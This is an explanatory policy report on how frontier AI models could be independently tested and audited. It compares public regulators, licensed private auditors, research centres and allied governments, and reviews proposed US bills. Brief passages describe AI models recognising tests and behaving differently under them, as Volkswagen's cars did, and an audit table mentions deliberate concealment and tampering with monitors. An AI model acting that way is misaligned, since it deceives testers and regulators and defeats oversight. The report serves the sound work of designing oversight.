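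AI is easier to supervise in one respect, because few companies train frontier models. Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 factories and could recheck only a sample. Mitch and colleagues note that having so few companies could allow closer and more tailored oversight, and a well-staffed regulator could examine every one.

The Gujarat result about incentives probably applies to AI testing too, because it concerns the auditors more than what they measure. The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. There is no comparable experiment on AI testers, and testers such as METR have published findings that embarrassed developers. But a tester that needs a developer's money, access or permission to publish has a similar incentive to report favorably, however honest its staff. The outside auditors in the White House accord report to the company's own board,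 whereas Gujarat's regulator received the audits even under the old system.

Volkswagen's case applies to AI too, and is more worrying there. AI models can often recognise a test, as the cars did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, but a model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. Prosecutors could punish Volkswagen for fraud, but a law that punishes only deliberate deception wouldn't cover a developer that was also misled by its model's test results. Testers would have to look for the difference in behaviour itself, by varying the test conditions and comparing the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

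The 737 MAX shows why a government needs experts who can question how a company classifies a danger, as well as whether it has met the limit for that class. Experts can question the classification without accident statistics. OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical capability levels involves a similar judgement, and an official who can't assess that judgement has to accept the company's answer.

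Penalties matter for AI as they did in Gujarat, where the factories that changed after honest reports were mainly those that risked closure. A leading developer could treat California's largest fine as a business expense. The EU can take a model off the market, which is closer to cutting off a factory's electricity.

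## Who else could do the checking, and what would it require?

The US government can take a model off the market, but no American law requires anyone to test it first. Congress could assign this testing to a public agency, licensed private auditors or government-funded research centres, and allied governments could share the work. These designs differ mainly in who pays the checkers and who can act on a bad result.

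### A public tester with legal powers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, describes a public tester in some detail in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Its plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write a safety framework, with thresholds expressed as model behaviour or test results. But a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle, and no new standard could reduce the public's margin of safety.

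Government examiners would test each model, including those used only by the company's staff, against those standards and the company's own thresholds. A separate team, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks, would inspect how the company works. ARI wants both because examiners could find that a model had crossed a threshold and nobody had acted, and inspectors could find that the company had never run the test. If the government and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could halt or recall a model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

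Under this design, the regulator could do all five checks, including checking whether the accepted level of risk is low enough, because it would have a mandate from Congress. Taxpayers would pay for it unless Congress charged developers, as New York will to fund its new office.

The agency could fail because it has too few staff or too much power. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that an administration with authority over releases could use that authority for reasons other than safety. He wants CAISI to get at least $100 million a year, whether it tests models itself or supervises private firms that do.

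### What private auditors would need to see

An audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved model and misses an internal version with fewer protections.
- The company changes a filter setting or adds a tool after the audit, so the result no longer describes what is running.
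- Each component is safe by itself, but the components are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected training system.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

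| Level | Time | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions with filters on or off, written reasoning, some internal documents | The model showed no sign of reliably helping with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, removable safeguards, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
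| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | The company hid no training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

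A level 1 audit gives little beyond partial evidence of a model's full ability, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, auditors can check the design of the company's tests, its safeguards and a sample of its conduct. They can monitor conduct continuously only from level 3, and they can't determine at any level how much risk is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 had some features of level 2. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, though both dates are uncertain. The EU can already legally demand white-box access, which is part of level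 3, but it still lacks proven tools for the rest, such as a way to account for a company's computing use that would expose a hidden training run.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they consider these figures very uncertain. At those prices, one level 2 audit for each of five leading developers would cost at least $5 million. That is a third of the $15 million that Sexton gives as CAISI's budget, and half of the more recent $10 million figure, but a small expense for the companies. Finding enough skilled auditors will probably be harder than funding the audits.

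A private auditor can report to the company, the public and perhaps a regulator, but it can't stop a release. The company usually pays the auditor, which creates the incentive that the Gujarat trial removed. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. From level 3, the auditor's payment could no longer come from the company it audits. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

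Several people who worked on the paper belong to organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from its proposals. They also know better than most what testers currently fail to see.

### Who checks the standard itself?

A company could follow a weak safety framework perfectly and pass its audit. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are meant to prevent this. In the model described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets a safety outcome, and licensed private organisations use their own tools to examine whether AI systems achieve it. Fathom has spent two years developing the idea and has an interest in calling it mainstream, but in 2026 Virginia did order a study of it and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot. Fathom would keep the system voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and make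 it compulsory where the harm could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed something similar for federal law in June 2026. According to Fathom, the company wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". It asked for licensed evaluators, pooled funding to help build the field, and protections against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. CAISI would set the safety outcomes, and the government could block or deter deployment if an outside assessment found unacceptable risk. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, likens the plan to FAA certification of aircraft and notes that the government could also reverse a deployment.

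Anthropic would benefit from parts of its plan. It already employs people to run such tests, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer, and the same rules would bind its rivals. A process set out in law would also protect it from improvised orders, although it published the plan two days before the Commerce Department's export control directive of 12 June. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is more than OpenAI offered that month.

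ARI sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet, so under its proposal government examiners would do all the checking at first. Once a cabinet-level official certified that there were enough accredited verifiers for a given risk, the government and a private verifier of the developer's choice would both examine that risk. Eventually two private verifiers would examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. If the verifiers that developers chose regularly reported fewer problems than the assigned ones, the regulator would have reason to suspect leniency. The government would still do some examinations to keep the skill, and it would always judge for itself whether a framework is good enough.

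### Research centres and allied governments

Under the third design, an agency would give a government-funded research centre, such as a national laboratory, a copy of a model or secure access to it. The centre's scientists would test the model and report back, and the agency would decide what to do. Such centres are well suited to checking whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, especially for nuclear weapons, and could also test a model's full ability and its safeguards. They would be less suited to monitoring a company's conduct from week to week. Taxpayers would pay for the work through the agency that sponsors the centre.

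These centres could also help with recruitment, since ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers for federal examiners. But like outside assessors of the NSA's tests, they may hesitate to contradict the agency that funds them.

Allied governments could divide the work. A developer would give the same version of a model to testers in two or more countries, and one team might test its ability to attack computer networks while another examined biological risks. The teams would compare results and publish what they could. UK AISI and CAISI worked together in this way on Kimi K3. Each government would pay for its own testers and could stop a release only in its own market, and only if its law allowed that, as EU law does but British law doesn't. Sharing results also makes it harder for one country's politicians to suppress them, because another government has a copy.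 But the arrangement fails if the developer's home government withholds the model, as Washington tried to do in September 2026.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so the compact could reach developers that an alliance would leave out. But a shared principle wouldn't give testers access to any model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. UK AISI may therefore have to rely on developers' consent for some time.

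Rival governments would need stronger proof than allied ones. Brundage and colleagues think checking an agreement between the United States and China may require level 4 assurance, which they consider infeasible today.

| Design | Checks it could make | Who pays | Who can stop a release | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tester with legal powers | All five | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency, subject to the courts | Too few staff, or political interference |
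| Licensed private auditors | All except the acceptable level of risk | Usually the developer | A regulator or court, after the auditor reports | Leniency towards a client |
| Government-funded research centres | Test design, full ability, safeguards | The sponsoring agency | The agency | Reluctance to contradict the sponsor |
| Allied governments | Test design, full ability, safeguards | Each government | Each government in its own market, where its law allows | The home government withholds the model |

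### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have put forward four main proposals, and none is law. The earliest is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, it would establish CAISI in law. CAISI would license the verifiers and set the safety outcomes, so the government would set the threshold. A verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

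The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of this provision.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later substantial modifications count towards that total, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer would write the threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says an auditor would certify that the company follows its framework, and for the largest developers a licensed verifier would judge whether the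 framework is adequate. The bill would give a private organisation much of the judgement that ARI would reserve for the government.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that neither this bill nor the June draft requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

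Trahan has since revised her bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep choosing their own thresholds.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer, which effectively gives the state the final say on the threshold. Of the four, it is the closest to how regulators treat medicines. In September, Schiff had also called for a law that puts independent monitors inside every frontier developer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

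The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican published on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes federal safety requirements, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws. Transformer reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and that the government could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most measures would not begin for 18 months. The federal government would set the minimum requirements, but until the sponsors write the bill, it is hard to know how much of each threshold a company could still choose.

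| Proposal | Who sets the threshold? | Who checks? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | State | Licensed private verifiers | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developer, subject to a private verifier's judgement | Private auditors and verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developer | New Commerce Department regulator sets up evaluations | The government |
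| MONITOR Act | State, through approval | New Commerce Department regulator sets up evaluations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act outline | State, at least for minimum requirements | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, in an emergency |

Many campaigners consider government standards essential. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand.

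### What if the tester runs out of time?

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June, would require testing by CAISI before a model is released. Khan examined the blueprint clause by clause and found that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. She concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

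A testing agency could quickly fall behind. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency has eight weeks to test each one. A full test takes one team six weeks, so a team that works 48 weeks a year can finish eight tests. Two teams can finish 16, so at least four of the 20 models would go on sale with their tests incomplete. A third team would raise the total to 24, which looks like enough.

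Three teams are enough only if the models arrive at regular intervals. Developers often release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026. If five models arrive in one week, three teams can finish three tests by week 6 but need until week 12 for the other two. The deadline falls in week 8, when those two tests are only a third complete. The agency would need five teams to be sure of finishing on time, but with 20 models a year those teams would be busy only half the time, and a budget committee might well question paying for the idle half.

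If harder tasks and larger token budgets stretch a full test to nine weeks, no team can meet an eight-week deadline. Hiring more teams would help only if they could split the test between them.

Congress could instead forbid a release until the test is finished. In the example, two developers would then wait four weeks past the deadline. They would have good reason to support a larger agency and perhaps to pay for it, whereas under OpenAI's rule an understaffed agency doesn't delay them past the deadline. But officials could then punish a company just by working slowly. A deadline that the agency could extend only with a court's permission would limit both problems, much as ARI proposes for emergency orders.

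Even a finished test wouldn't stop a release under OpenAI's blueprint. A bad result would matter only through government purchasing rules, publicity or later lawsuits, and Khan notes that the blueprint reduces liability to a single principle. She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had its methods and staff, California's rules would lapse with no working federal test in place.

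### The case against compulsory checks

Regulators can be slow. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, notes that AI developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration took until June 2026 to approve a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans had used for years. Delay could also harm security if it kept defenders from using a model that was better at finding security flaws. To reduce that harm, Sexton proposes testing models throughout development and giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Neither measure helps much if the agency has too few testing teams when the finished model arrives.

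More testers also mean more people who could leak secrets or lose control of a model. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping sensitive material in monitored environments and dividing it between auditors so few people see all of it. They cite a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure hardware that protected both the model and the tests. The result is encouraging, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so developers have reason to ask for proof that the method works at full scale before they hand over everything a level 3 audit requires.

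The risk of politicised approvals is a more serious objection, because the Fable 5 affair has already shown how quickly officials can remove a model without explaining their evidence. Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto, so Congress would be adding rules to an existing power. This is partly persuasive, because written criteria and prompt court review would make an arbitrary order easier to challenge, but a company could still lose weeks of sales before it won. Private verifiers offer less protection than their supporters suggest, since under the July FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still issue the order.

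Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies. Khan compares the tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. The fee itself looks modest, since a $1 million audit would be 1% of the smallest yearly training budget that ARI's plan covers. The wait could do more harm, because a start-up may have no other product to sell in the meantime.

Foreign rivals would keep working while a government tested a model. If a rival were four months behind, as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was behind Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, a six-week test would use up about a third of the lead. The loss would be smaller in practice because the developer could work on its next model during the test. Some customers might also turn to Chinese models while they waited, since an American law can't keep those models' weights off the internet. To avoid these losses, a government has to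 pay for enough testers to start work on the day a model arrives.
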